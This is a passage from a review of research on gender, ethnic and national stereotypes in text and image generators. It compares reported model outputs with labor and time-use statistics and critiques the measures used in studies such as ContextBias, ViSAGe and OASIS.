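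The stories had a larger share of women than the American workforce in all but the most male-dominated jobs. An excess of women can therefore appear without a gender field, though the field may affect its size. Testing that would require the same model to write profiles with and without the field. Gadhia and colleagues deliberately included some male-dominated jobs whose workers OLMo 3 had portrayed as women in a preliminary test. But in that test the model overrepresented women in nearly all of the 84 jobs they considered.

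OLMo 3's developers publish the model at several stages of training, so Gadhia and colleagues could see when the share of women rose. The *base model* has learned only to predict text. Three further stages train it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, then on tasks with checkable solutions. The odds that a profile described a woman were 2.3 times the base model's after the first of these stages, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. An increase of 3.1 times in the odds would raise a 50% share of women to 76%. Carpenters remained the least likely to be women and secretaries among the most likely, so the extra training raised the share of women without removing the stereotypes about particular jobs.

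Mentioning a degree doubled the odds that a profile described a woman. This complicates the comparison with labor statistics, which combine workers with and without degrees. For instance, the official share of women among all mechanics may not be the right reference for mechanics with degrees.

GPT-2, an older model, behaved differently. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) analyzed 396,000 sentences in which the prompt described a person and GPT-2 supplied the job. For most jobs, the results reflected the gender and ethnic skews in American labor statistics, and where they differed, they leaned toward equal shares of men and women. GPT-2 predates the additional training that is now standard, so language models may not inherently assign one gender to each job. However, this test specified the person and asked for the job, so it is not equivalent to a test that specifies the job.

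### From nationality to job

The same reversed design can test stereotypes about nationality. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023), Salinas, Shah and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA to suggest jobs for a friend in the United States who had been laid off and might have to return to a named country. They collected 50 answers for each combination of 19 countries, two sets of pronouns and three wordings.

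ChatGPT recommended software and engineering jobs to Mexicans in less than 15% of answers on each of the three wordings. For every other nationality, it recommended them in over 90% of answers on two of the three. The median salary of the jobs it suggested was about $30,000 for Mexicans and at least $85,000 for every other nationality. LLaMA also suggested the lowest salaries for Mexicans, but the difference was smaller.

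But when the prompt named no country, ChatGPT's suggestions had median salaries of only $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. The Mexican figure is therefore extreme compared with other countries but fairly close to this baseline. This may be because ChatGPT treated most of the foreign friends, but not the Mexicans, as skilled workers who needed a job to keep a visa. The baseline can't confirm or rule out this explanation, because its prompt also left out the risk of having to leave the country.

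Labor statistics would be a poor standard for judging job recommendations. Even if many Mexican immigrants have low-paid jobs, that is no reason to recommend one to somebody whose skills are unknown. Salinas and colleagues therefore define fairness as giving every nationality roughly the same recommendations.

In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025), Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues extended the test to 25 countries, four sets of pronouns and prompts in English, Spanish and German. They ran 300,000 prompts on five models from the Llama family. Some models combined stereotypes about gender and nationality. For example, Latxa, a version of Llama 2 with further training in Basque, often suggested project management for Canadian men and caregiving or cleaning for Canadian women.

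Models trained to follow instructions had the most even recommendations. Part of this advantage may come from sample size, because Llama 3 produced only 7,837 job suggestions in English, while its instruction-trained version produced 281,124. Across 25 countries and 22 job categories, the smaller number averages about 14 suggestions per combination. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues measured bias as the distance from an even distribution, and small samples look uneven by chance. Their result doesn't contradict the shift toward women in OLMo 3, because their prompts specified the person's pronouns, whereas OLMo 3 had to choose a gender.

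Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *StereoTales*, having 23 recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one trait, such as a region of origin or a type of work, and three language models extracted the character's other traits from the finished story. Le Jeune and colleagues recorded a link between the given trait and an extracted one when the extracted trait was at least twice as common as expected and the difference was statistically significant.

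Two models linked sub-Saharan African characters to agriculture, but six linked them to science and technology. A model can therefore skew the occupations of people from a region without giving them low-status work. The method is less suited to gender, because a group that makes up half of all characters can be at most twice as common as expected. With a different method, *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found that twelve models linked gender strongly to occupation but less strongly to education and social class.

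For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune and colleagues asked 247 people in Britain whether each link reinforced a harmful stereotype and, separately, whether the pattern was common in reality. Of the 50 links rated most harmful, most raters considered 26 common in reality and 18 not. The 26 include the link between women and administrative jobs, and the 18 include the link between Jewish people and business, finance or law. The ratings measure what people believe rather than how common the patterns are, but they show that many people regard a stereotype as harmful even when they think it is accurate.

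Choosing a reference to compare profiles against is especially hard when a prompt mentions a war. In *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts*, Aizaz and Nguyen (2026) had five models fill in 3,200 short profiles of Palestinians and Israelis, including age, job and social class. When the prompt mentioned the war in Gaza, some models more often described Palestinians as scrap collectors or water carriers, while still describing Israelis as software engineers and designers. In Gemini's profiles, 42.5% of Palestinian children were street vendors or water carriers.

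Aizaz and Nguyen note that the war has forced many Palestinian children out of school and into work, so the difference is partly realistic. They had no labor statistics to show how much of it is exaggerated. The template also said the child "worked as" something, which encouraged the models to invent a job, although they often answered "student" for Israeli children. Telling the models to avoid harmful assumptions changed the gender mix considerably but had no consistent effect on the jobs.

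Models that invent a skewed set of people don't necessarily make biased decisions about real ones. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) asked language models to generate names for workers in India. The models used too few surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, the official terms for groups that have historically faced exclusion. But the same models showed little or no bias on average when they were given a clear job description and compared candidates for the job.

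### How text compares with images

Image generators and language models both tend to give nearly everyone in a job the same gender, and both show manual workers as overwhelmingly male. Black workers are missing from many jobs in both the written profiles and DALL-E 2's images.

Image and text audits differ mainly on professional jobs. Stable Diffusion's images of programmers included almost no women, while most of the software developers in Gemini's text were women. Image audits mostly find a shift toward men, and text audits more often find a shift toward women.

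The OLMo 3 results suggest that the additional training of language models may explain some of this. DALL-E 3's images are a further hint, since Hammad and Sowah got mostly women when OpenAI's system rewrote their prompts. But the text and image audits used different models, jobs and prompts, so they are not a controlled comparison.

Text audits may find more Hispanic workers and fewer white ones than image audits simply because a worker described as Hispanic in a language model's text could look white in a picture.

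Text can also include details that are hard to show in pictures, such as pay. In the jobs with suitable data, the median pay gap was $7,592 a year in men's favor. The median gap was zero in the profiles written by three of the four models that van der Linden and colleagues tested, though these models portrayed most jobs as almost entirely male or female.

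## Everyday activities and changes of setting

Most tests of generative models use prompts that name a job, but people also ask for pictures of someone doing laundry or watching television. Image generators stereotype these activities too, though usually less completely than jobs. Researchers have also asked for pictures of workers in settings unrelated to their jobs, to see which details of the job remain.

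### Activities compared with jobs

Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest test of activities. Of their 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, 1,405 describe activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 jobs. Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied the activities by writing short phrases about things they had recently done. The list is therefore closer to ordinary life than one that researchers invent, and includes brushing one's teeth and going to a pet blessing at church.

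Each prompt began with "a person" or one of four substitutes, such as "someone" or "a colleague". The researchers generated 40 images per wording with each of five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion). They kept 2,293,295 of the 3,217,000 images, then grouped similar prompts and averaged women's share of the images across the five models.

Women made up 88% of the figures in images of baby care, 85% for crafts and 83% for shopping. They made up 34% for regular work, 24% for money-making, 8% for car maintenance and 2% for football. The money-making group also includes "worrying about money and time".

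Most job prompts produced almost only men, but women's share ranged from about 0% in installation jobs to 96% in nursing. Activities were spread more evenly between the extremes, although many still produced almost no women. Place prompts produced far more men than women. Objects were the most balanced, with most near 40% women. An audit that tests only jobs will therefore make a model's images look more divided by gender than they generally are. The comparison is slightly uneven because Girrbach and colleagues dropped prompts with too few usable images, which removed 17% to 24% of the activities, depending on the model, but at most five of the 575 jobs.

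For 365 of the jobs, the images could also be compared with the American workforce. The images showed a larger share of men than the workforce in 79% to 88% of the jobs where most workers are men, depending on the model, but a larger share of women in only 41% to 63% of the jobs where most workers are women. This fits the smaller audits of jobs, whose results agree for male-dominated work and conflict for female-dominated work.

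Figures generated with musical instruments also skewed toward men. People tend to associate flutes and violins with women, and women did appear more often with these instruments than with drums or guitars. But women made up only 27% of the figures across all the instruments.

### Who does the laundry

Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate real differences in activities as they do in jobs, but write that no statistics exist to test this. Such statistics do exist for many household and leisure activities. In 2025, interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over and asked each to go through the previous day activity by activity.

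The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* lists the percentages of men and women who did each activity on an average day. For example, 23.9% of women and 8.4% of men did laundry. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, women's share of an activity's participants is *w*/(*w* + *m*), where *w* and *m* are the percentages for women and men. For laundry, this share is 74%. Women slightly outnumber men in the population, which would add at most about a percentage point.

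This calculation counts someone who spent five minutes on laundry the same as someone who spent three hours. A photograph shows a single moment, so women's share of the time spent may be a better reference for images. Weighting each percentage by the average time per participant (1.11 hours for women and 0.86 for men) puts that share at 79%. The table repeats both calculations for other activities, with all figures in percent.

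| Activity in the images | Women in images | Survey category | Women among participants | Women's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 68 | Laundry | 74 | 79 |
| Dishes | 66 | Kitchen and food cleanup | 68 | 71 |
| Cleaning and vacuuming | 56 | Interior cleaning | 67 | 69 |
| Baby care | 88 | Physical care of household children | 65 | 69 |
| Baking | 76 | Food and drink preparation | 55 | 62 |
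| Grocery shopping | 76 | Grocery shopping | 57 | 59 |
| Pets | 81 | Animals and pets | 59 | 59 |
| Volunteering | 82 | Volunteering | 51 | 50 |
| Watching TV | 13 | Watching TV | 49 | 46 |
| Gaming | 9 | Playing games | 40 | 31 |
| Mowing | 3 or 15 | Lawn and garden care | 44 | 33 |
| Car maintenance | 8 | Vehicles | 24 | 16 |

The models drew somewhat fewer women doing laundry and cleaning than the survey would predict, and about as many washing dishes, so they did not exaggerate women's share of ordinary housework. Girrbach and colleagues call an activity "female-dominated" when women make up at least 70% of the people depicted. By that standard, laundry is female-dominated in American homes but not in the images.

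Nearly equal numbers of men and women watch television, and men watch only a little longer, yet 87% of the figures the models showed watching it were men. The models also showed too few women playing games, and too many looking after babies, shopping for groceries and volunteering.

These results support the suspicion that the images exaggerate gender differences in some activities, but the table probably overstates how common this is. Most of its rows come from a list of the ten most female and ten most male groups of activities in the images, and groups chosen for being extreme are likely to look exaggerated next to any statistic. The figures for laundry, dishes and cleaning come from a separate analysis of 105 household chores, which included chores with a balanced gender split as well as lopsided ones.

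One comparison outside the table goes against the stereotype. Women made up 41% of the figures in images of job interviews and 46% in images of job applications, but about 25% of the people who looked for work or had an interview on an average day. The 25% is a rough estimate because only about 70 people in the survey did either.

### What time diaries cannot settle

The survey's categories are often broader than the activities in the prompts. "Lawn and garden care" covers tending flowers as well as mowing, so if women do more of the gardening and men more of the mowing, women's share of mowing is below 44%, perhaps far below. Baking is only one kind of food preparation, and the child care category includes older children as well as babies.

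The figures for the images also depend on how the researchers grouped the prompts. Mowing was 3% women when they grouped all the activities and 15% when they regrouped only the chores. One group of chores combines taking out the trash, which the models mostly showed men doing, with general housework, which they mostly showed women doing, so its overall figure of 42% women looks fairly balanced.

The survey records only a person's main activity at each moment, so someone who folds laundry in front of the television is counted as doing only one of them. Estimates for rare activities have wide margins of error. Only about 140 respondents worked on a vehicle, so the 24% figure could easily be off by 7 points.

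The choice of survey year matters more for some activities than for others. Figures for 2024 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of the population engaging in selected household activities* put women at 73% of the people doing laundry, almost the same as in 2025, but 39% of those doing lawn and garden care, compared with 44% in 2025. A government shutdown left the 2025 survey without diaries for six weeks in the fall, and the bureau can't say how much this affected the results. Over a longer period, the share of men who cooked or cleaned up on an average day rose from 35% in 2003 to 46% in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *46 percent of men did food preparation or cleanup on average day* (2018), and reached 58% in 2025. Girrbach and colleagues checked the chores against research on who usually does them, but their main source dates from 1989.

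The survey also covers only the United States. That suits an activity list written by Americans, but the data give no guidance on what someone in Japan or Nigeria should see.

None of these problems can explain the result for television. The category matches the prompt, about three quarters of Americans watch on a given day, and both ways of counting give nearly equal shares. Labeling errors are also unlikely to explain it, since the program that assigned perceived gender matched human labels on 228 of 229 test images.

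### Activities without statistics

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (Porikli and Porikli, 2025) compared pairs of similar activities, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. Flux-1 produced mostly white men with beards and hats for "a person making pizza", and mainly younger-looking Asian women for "a person making sushi". Basketball players were mostly men, while volleyball players were more often women and more often white. All the people shown eating watermelon were white women.

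The contrast between the two kinds of cook rules out a general tendency to draw men, as does the contrast between children's drawings of scientists and teachers. The food's origin could explain the difference in ethnicity, but it is hard to see why it should change the cook's gender. Porikli and Porikli show four images of each activity and give no counts for individual activities, so the size of these differences is unknown.

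They do give percentages for groups of actions. In Stable Diffusion's images, 87% of the figures in negative actions such as fighting were men, while the figures in positive actions such as studying were split almost evenly between men and women. (The positive figures are 53% women in the text but 53% men in the table.) Black people made up 45% of the figures in the negative actions and 16% in the positive ones. Flux-1's images had a smaller gender difference and no such racial difference, with Black people making up 15% of the figures in the negative actions and 18% in the positive ones.

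Some of the gender difference may be realistic, since men probably do get into more fights. Porikli and Porikli compared the models with Google image results for the same prompts, not with statistics on who performs these actions. The search results also leaned toward men for negative actions, but showed much less racial difference between positive and negative actions.

### Taking workers away from work

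In the usual test, it is hard to tell whether a white coat on a doctor is a stereotype, because many doctors wear one at work. But hardly any doctor wears one to exercise in a park. If a model still draws the coat there, base rates can't explain it, and the model associates the coat with the word "doctor" regardless of what the doctor is doing. Ghosh and colleagues found similar evidence in images of Egyptians in planes wearing pharaohs' headcloths.

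In *ContextBias*, Kolli and colleagues applied this idea to 92 jobs. Some prompts named only the job, as in "a photo of a doctor". Others added a place or activity that suits the job, such as a clinic, or an unrelated one, such as a supermarket or a park. Including rewordings, there were 1,656 prompts. Four models (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image) each generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 66,240. A multimodal model recorded 30 kinds of detail in every image, including clothes, objects and perceived gender.

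The table shows how often some of these details appeared across all three kinds of prompt, from the lowest of the four models to the highest. The last column gives the largest difference between kinds of prompt in any one model.

| Job and detail | Share, % | Largest difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| Dancer, woman | 98–100 | 4 |
| Nurse, woman | 99 | 5 |
| Mechanic, man | 94–100 | 8 |
| Scientist, coat | 31–50 | 3 |
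| Pharmacist, coat | 31–50 | 5 |
| Doctor, coat | 31–50 | 12 |
| Surgeon, scrubs | 4–19 | 12 |
| Baker, apron | 31–33 | 4 |
| Welder, gloves | 29–32 | 3 |
| Construction worker, helmet | 17–28 | 9 |

Gender was the most stable detail, but its stability is the weakest evidence of stereotyping. Nurses at the supermarket are as likely to be women as nurses on a ward, so an accurate model would also keep the gender mix the same. The skew still has to be judged by comparing the 99% women in the images with the 87% in the workforce. The new finding is that hospital scenery doesn't cause the skew, which remains without it. The result also bears on the disagreement about Stable Diffusion XL. In Gupta and Brown's audit, 40% of the model's nurses were men, but here 99% were women, as in the audits that contradict that figure.

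The coats, aprons and gloves are better evidence of a fixed association. Scientists and pharmacists wore coats almost as often in unrelated settings as elsewhere, and welders still wore gloves. The results for doctors differed between models. The coat's frequency met the researchers' standard for stability in Stable Diffusion XL and Qwen-Image, but varied by 8 points in FLUX.1 and 12 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

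The percentages for clothes may be too low. Kolli and colleagues describe them as shares of images, but they may instead be shares of all the garments in the images. That would explain why the figures are so uniform. In Qwen-Image, coats on scientists and shirts on farmers are both at 50%, and in the other three models both are close to a third. If the percentages are shares of garments, a doctor in a coat, a shirt and trousers would count as one-third coat, and a figure of 33% could mean that every doctor wore a coat. The entropy calculation also requires shares that add up to 100%, whereas shares of images would add up to more than that when people wear several garments.

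A user might also want the coat, since someone who asks for a doctor in a park presumably wants viewers to recognize a doctor. An illustrator given the same request might add a stethoscope. The coat shows that the association is fixed, but whether the coat is a mistake depends on what the picture is for. It is harder to defend here because the prompts asked for a photo.

Kolli and colleagues chose their published examples from 96,310 labels to illustrate stable associations. Facial expressions and accessories changed more with the setting. The tests for stability are also weak, because each model produced only 180 images per job across the three kinds of prompt. Even the 12-point difference in doctors' coats was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that a detail stayed the same.

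The same problem affects the claim that rewording the prompts makes little difference. Kolli and colleagues report that 93% of the links between jobs and details did not change significantly, but the average detail appeared in only about 1% of the images. Details that rare would rarely produce a significant difference. Camera details, which were far more common, showed no significant change only 65% of the time.

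### What the entropy measure misses

Kolli and colleagues summarize each kind of detail with the score 1 − H/log *n*, where H is the entropy of the labels and *n* is the number of possible labels. A score of 0 means all labels are equally common, and a score of 1 means every image has the same label.

Like entropy, the score does not depend on which label is most common. If a model showed every doctor in a white coat at the clinic and in a tracksuit in the park, the score would be 1 in both places, even though the clothes fully suited each setting. A high score in unrelated settings is therefore no evidence that details of the job persist. The researchers acknowledge that the score also does not distinguish a stereotype from an accurate regularity.

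The result also depends on whether images of different jobs are combined before scoring. Suppose people in half the jobs always appear in coats and people in the other half always appear in overalls. Each job scores 1, but the combined images are evenly split and score 0. If everyone then appeared in a T-shirt in an unrelated setting, the combined score would rise to 1, while each job's score would stay at 1.

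In the experiment, the combined score rose from 0.452 with no setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one, the result given in the paper's abstract. The average score for individual jobs fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings therefore made different jobs look more alike, but did not make images of the same job more uniform on average.

A second score does track particular labels. It divides a label's percentage by one plus the largest difference between kinds of prompt, in percentage points, so even a small difference lowers it sharply. Three of the models showed dancers as women in every image, which gives a score of 100. FLUX.1 showed them as women in 98% of images, with a difference of 4 points, and its score is about 20. The plain percentages are more informative than either score.

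### Searching for skewed wording

Kolli and colleagues chose their settings in advance. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, let a program look for wording that produces a skew. A language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to mention gender. At each step the program scores the possible continuations and keeps the best ten. The score is

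log(probability of the text) + λ × log(probability that the images show the target gender).

The first term favors natural sentences. The second comes from classifiers applied to the image model's internal activity partway through generation, averaged over several random starting points. Raising λ puts more weight on skew and less on natural wording.

The search could shift the gender balance of the same job toward either men or women. With ordinary prompts from the language model, 73% of the engineers generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were men and 21% were women. Searching for prompts that produced men raised their share to 84%, and searching for prompts that produced women raised theirs to 68%. Among nurses, the search for men raised their share from 40% to 61%, and the search for women raised theirs from 52% to 87%. Prompts that produced men often described concentration or serious expressions,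 while those that produced women described warmth, happiness or clothes.

The program keeps only prompts that produce a skew, so its figures of 84% men and 68% women show how far wording can change a model's output. They do not estimate what a user would get by asking for an engineer, because they do not measure how often people use such wording. That estimate would need a sample of prompts that people actually type.

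Some of the prompts also reveal the gender they are meant to leave open. Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed it explicitly or through a pronoun, but one of their published examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being". Another describes an engineer serving cake in a red dress and a pearl. A model that draws a woman for either prompt is mostly following the description.

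The headline figures overstate how well the search worked for activities. With ordinary wording, 35% of the images showed men and 35% showed women. Searching for women raised their share to 52% but also raised men's to 48%, so among images with a recognizable gender, women's share rose only from 50% to 52%. Searching for men had a much larger effect, producing 73% men and 7% women.

Telling the language model to write subtly stereotyped prompts, without any search, often worked as well as the search or better. Flux produced 81% men with these prompts, compared with 61% to 68% with the search. The search was at a disadvantage with Flux because limited computing power allowed only one random starting point per prompt.

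Prompt search is more useful for finding weaknesses that a standard list of prompts misses. Plitsis and colleagues tried it on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to balance gender. Standard job prompts produced 49% men, close to an even split. The search found wording that produced 76% men, and the language model's own stereotyped prompts produced 73%.

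## Prompts that name a nationality

Official statistics rarely cover the clothes and belongings that a model adds when a prompt names a nationality. Some researchers estimate the missing base rates. Others compare images of different countries, or look for clothes that would be out of place anywhere, such as a robe on a soccer field.

### The first comparisons between countries

For *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion in 2022 for photos of men of different nationalities with their cars. The American's car was shiny and new, while the Ethiopian's and the Iraqi's were broken or in bad condition. Prompts about houses gave similar results. Images of "an Ethiopian man" often showed someone who looked malnourished, and images of "an Iraqi man" could include war or soldiers. The researchers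 published two images per prompt and no counts, so the examples show that such pictures were easy to get but not how common they were.

Cars in Ethiopia are probably older on average than cars in the United States, so part of the contrast may be realistic. The model's responses to prompts that specified wealth are better evidence of a stereotype. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for an African man with a "fancy house" or a "mansion", the model still drew a simple hut or a broken structure. Adding "wealthy" put the man in a suit but did not improve the house. Google's image search found an African man in front of an ornate house, so such pictures existed online.

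The researchers also generated 100 images of each of several household objects without naming a place, then repeated the prompts with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". When the prompt named no place, 99% of front doors and 96% of kitchens most resembled the North American versions, even though most of the world's front doors are outside North America. Europe was not among the options, so we can't tell from this test whether the model's default is American or more broadly Western.

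Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, applied the same idea to people. They had Stable Diffusion 2.1 produce 50 front-facing photos of "a person" and 50 more for each of six continents and 27 countries. They compared the sets using CLIP embeddings, where a score closer to 1 means two images are more alike. The images of "a person" scored 0.71 against those of Europeans and 0.68 against North Americans, but only 0.43 against Africans and 0.41 against Asians. Pairs that people judged "very similar" mostly scored above 0.63. Since about 60% of the world's population lives in Asia, the model's default person is far from typical.

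Their result for Oceania is less clear-cut. The "person from Oceania" resembled Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) much more than Papua New Guineans (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan call this an erasure of Indigenous peoples, who they say form a majority in Oceania. The claim about a majority is wrong for the region as a whole, because more than two thirds of its people live in Australia and New Zealand, where most are not Indigenous. Still, an accurate set of 50 would include about ten Papua New Guineans, and a similarity of 0.31 suggests that the model produced few or none.

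They also ran Stable Diffusion's results through a program that detects sexualized pictures, because the model kept returning black images with a warning about unsuitable content. The average score was 0.77 for images of Venezuelan women, 0.39 for Indian women and 0.16 for British women. No base rate is needed to judge this gap, because all the prompts asked for a front-facing photo and nothing about real women in these countries would explain it.

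Newer models have a similar default. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) tested five open models, including Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.1, on six countries. The prompts covered food, buildings, wildlife, and people such as doctors and farmers. When the prompt named no country, the images most resembled those for the United States, with a similarity of 0.89. This was about the same as the similarity between China and Korea (0.89) or Kenya and Nigeria (0.86). The United States was the only Western country of the six, so this default too could be broadly Western.

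### Counting visual stereotypes for 135 nationalities

In *ViSAGe*, Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024) counted stereotypes in generated images instead of picking examples by hand. They started with SeeGULL, an existing collection of written stereotypes that pairs nationalities with attributes, such as Mexicans with sombreros and Germans with being practical. A picture can show a sombrero but can't easily show practicality, so the researchers first had to identify the visual attributes. Three annotators rated how far they agreed that an image could show each of 1,994 attributes. All three lived in the United States, and they identified as Asian, European and North American. The researchers kept the 385 attributes that all three agreed an image could show. These include concrete things such as hats and elephants, but also judgments such as "poor" and "fashionable", which a viewer has to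 infer.

They then generated 15 images per nationality with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three annotators, again living in the United States but identifying with various nationalities, looked at each image beside a list of attributes. Half of the attributes were stereotypes of that nationality and half were visual attributes drawn at random from the rest. The annotators ticked whatever they saw and drew a box around the part of the picture that showed it. From these answers the researchers calculated a score for each nationality:

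stereotypical tendency = average share of ticks for stereotyped attributes ÷ average share of ticks for random attributes.

In images of Sudanese people, annotators marked the stereotyped attributes as present 38% of the time and the random ones about 1.4% of the time, a ratio of 27. Across all nationalities, stereotyped attributes were about three times as likely to appear as random ones. The published figures average about 12% for stereotyped attributes and 4% for random ones, so a typical stereotype was missing from most of the images.

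The ratio is also unstable. Annotators never saw the random attributes for 20 of the 105 nationalities with enough data, which makes the ratio infinite. It is infinite both for Togolese people, whose stereotypes appeared 35% of the time, and for Moroccans, whose stereotypes appeared 1% of the time. For 18 nationalities, random attributes were more common than stereotyped ones. Nepal appears twice, with a ratio of 5.9 as "Nepali" and 0.6 as "Nepal". The people are the same, so the difference must come from the wording of the prompt, the attributes on the list or chance.

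The ratio also doesn't distinguish stereotypes from facts. The attributes that annotators most often saw in Sudanese people were "dark", "thin", "skinny" and "underweight". Most Sudanese people have dark skin, so an accurate set of images would score well above random on that attribute. The ratio resembles the representativeness ratio of Bordalo and colleagues, which identifies the attributes that distinguish a group from others, whether or not anyone exaggerates them. Checking whether the images exaggerate thinness would require a comparison with health surveys, which Jha and colleagues did not make.

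Their second test comes closer to showing a fixed association. They added attributes to the prompts, some stereotypical of the nationality and some not, and compared the results with images from prompts that named only the nationality. For 121 of 135 nationalities, the nationality-only images were more like the stereotyped images than the others. Without such a tendency, the number should be around 68. Images of a Bangladeshi person looked much like those of both a "poor" and a "rich" Bangladeshi person, whereas images of rich and poor Swiss people looked quite different from each other. As with the African mansion, adding an attribute that went against the stereotype only partly changed the image.

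### Turbans, sombreros and assumed base rates

None of these studies compared images with the real share of people who have a trait. Dehdashtian and colleagues tried to do so with their OASIS score, which counts only the amount by which a stereotyped trait's share of the images exceeds its real share. They generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three models and used CLIP to label them. The table shows some of their results in percent, with the basis for each real share in the last column.

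| Prompt and trait | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian, man | 50 | 98.0 | 99.8 | 83.6 | population |
| Iranian, turban | 0.2 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 38.2 | no source named |
| Iranian, beard | 34 | 96.6 | 99.7 | 83.5 | no source named |
| Iranian, traditional clothes | 50 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 56.1 | placeholder |
| Indian, man | 51 | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 | population |
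| Indian, tilak or bindi (forehead mark) | 50 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 86.7 | placeholder |
| Mexican, man | 48 | 95.1 | 85.0 | 50.1 | population |
| Mexican, sombrero | 50 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 58.6 | placeholder |
| Mexican, embroidered clothes | 50 | 82.6 | 45.9 | 94.2 | placeholder |
| Mexican, mustache | 25 | 77.8 | 34.1 | 84.7 | half of men |

The paper's appendix explains that where precise statistics were hard to find, the researchers treated a trait as a personal choice and assigned it a 50% chance. They therefore assumed that half of all Mexicans wear sombreros and half of all men have a mustache. The sombrero figure is wrong, and placeholders like these can hide a stereotype or create one. Stable Diffusion 3 put sombreros on 17.6% of Mexicans and scored zero, because 17.6% is below the assumed 50%. If 1% of Mexicans wear one on an ordinary day, its score should be about 17, and the scores of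 the other two models should rise from 7 and 9 to about 56 and 58.

Dehdashtian and colleagues criticize equal shares as a standard because it would require half of the Iranians a model depicts to wear turbans. This makes the placeholder particularly awkward, since their own standard lets a model put sombreros on half of the Mexicans it depicts without penalty.

The gender results still hold because about half the people in each country are men. All three models drew far too many men for Iran, and both versions of Stable Diffusion drew too many for India and Mexico. FLUX.1 drew too many women for India, at 68% of its figures. OASIS scores this as zero because the list of stereotypes included "man" but not "woman".

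The turban result also holds up. The real share of 0.2% has no named source, but even if it were 5%, all three models would exceed it by more than 20 points. Labeling errors are also unlikely to explain the result. CLIP might mistake a woman's headscarf for a turban, but only 0.2% of Stable Diffusion 3's Iranians were women. In FLUX.1's images, 16.4% were women, and even if CLIP mislabeled all of them, at least 21.8% of the figures would be men in turbans. The models do not put turbans on everyone from Asia, since they put them on 0.1% to 2.2% of Indians, compared with a stated real share of 2%.

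Statistics on beards aren't needed to show that the images overrepresent bearded Iranians. Only about half of Iranians are men, so even if every man had a beard, the real share could not be much above 50%. Part of the excess arises because the images show so few women.

According to CLIP, 50.1% of FLUX.1's Mexicans were men and 84.7% had mustaches, so more than a third of the people pictured would have to be women with mustaches. At least one of the two labels must be badly wrong. The researchers report that CLIP identified mustaches with 95% accuracy in photographs of celebrities, but few celebrities have one, so a program that never reported a mustache would also do well on that test. The scores for traditional clothes, forehead marks, sombreros and embroidery can't be used until someone finds real-world data. The shares themselves are still informative, since even without a survey it is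 doubtful that 58.6% of Mexicans wear sombreros.

Dehdashtian and colleagues also argue that stereotypes are worse for countries with fewer internet users, because the models learn from online pictures. Of the three countries compared, India has the most users and the lowest scores, and Iran has the fewest users and the highest. The explanation is plausible, but this order would occur by chance one time in six, and many of the scores are based on placeholders.

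### Jobs combined with a nationality

Adding a nationality to a prompt can change the gender of the worker in the image. Dehdashtian and colleagues generated about 100 images of doctors with each model. The table compares the percentage of men in those images with the percentage in images of people from each country.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
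| Doctor | 93 | 78 | 93 |
| Indian person | 78.5 | 78.1 | 31.6 |
| Indian doctor | 97 | 98 | 100 |
| Iranian person | 98 | 99.8 | 83.6 |
| Iranian doctor | 98 | 100 | 100 |

Stable Diffusion 3 drew 78% of doctors as men when the prompt named no nationality, and 100% when it asked for Iranian doctors. The model drew almost every Iranian as a man, whatever the job, so this rise is not good evidence of a stereotype about Iranian medicine in particular. FLUX.1 drew mostly women for "Indian person", yet all of its Indian doctors were men, even though a few of its doctors without a nationality were women. Neither "Indian" nor "doctor" alone explains that result. An auditor who tested jobs and nationalities separately would have expected more women among the Indian doctors than among doctors in general.

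The researchers don't report what share of doctors in India or Iran are women. None of the 100 images of Iranian doctors showed a woman, which could be accurate only if women held fewer than about one in 25 medical jobs there.

Ghosh and colleagues found that adding caste or religion to prompts about Indian workers changed how Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 depicted them. A Brahmin professor, from the highest caste, sat in what looked like a classroom. A Dalit professor, from a long-excluded group outside the caste system, taught outdoors with students on the ground. A Hindu surgeon wore a surgical cap, while a Muslim surgeon wore a religious skullcap. The skullcap is the clearest error, because surgeons of any religion need sterile headwear. The researchers generated 25 Stable Diffusion images per prompt but published only selected examples, so the frequency of these patterns is unknown.

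### Clothes that do not change with the activity

Few people dress the same way to play golf, cook and sit on a plane, so generated images that show the same clothes for every activity suggest a stereotype, even without population data. Ghosh and colleagues measured how little the clothes varied between activities across their 16 countries.

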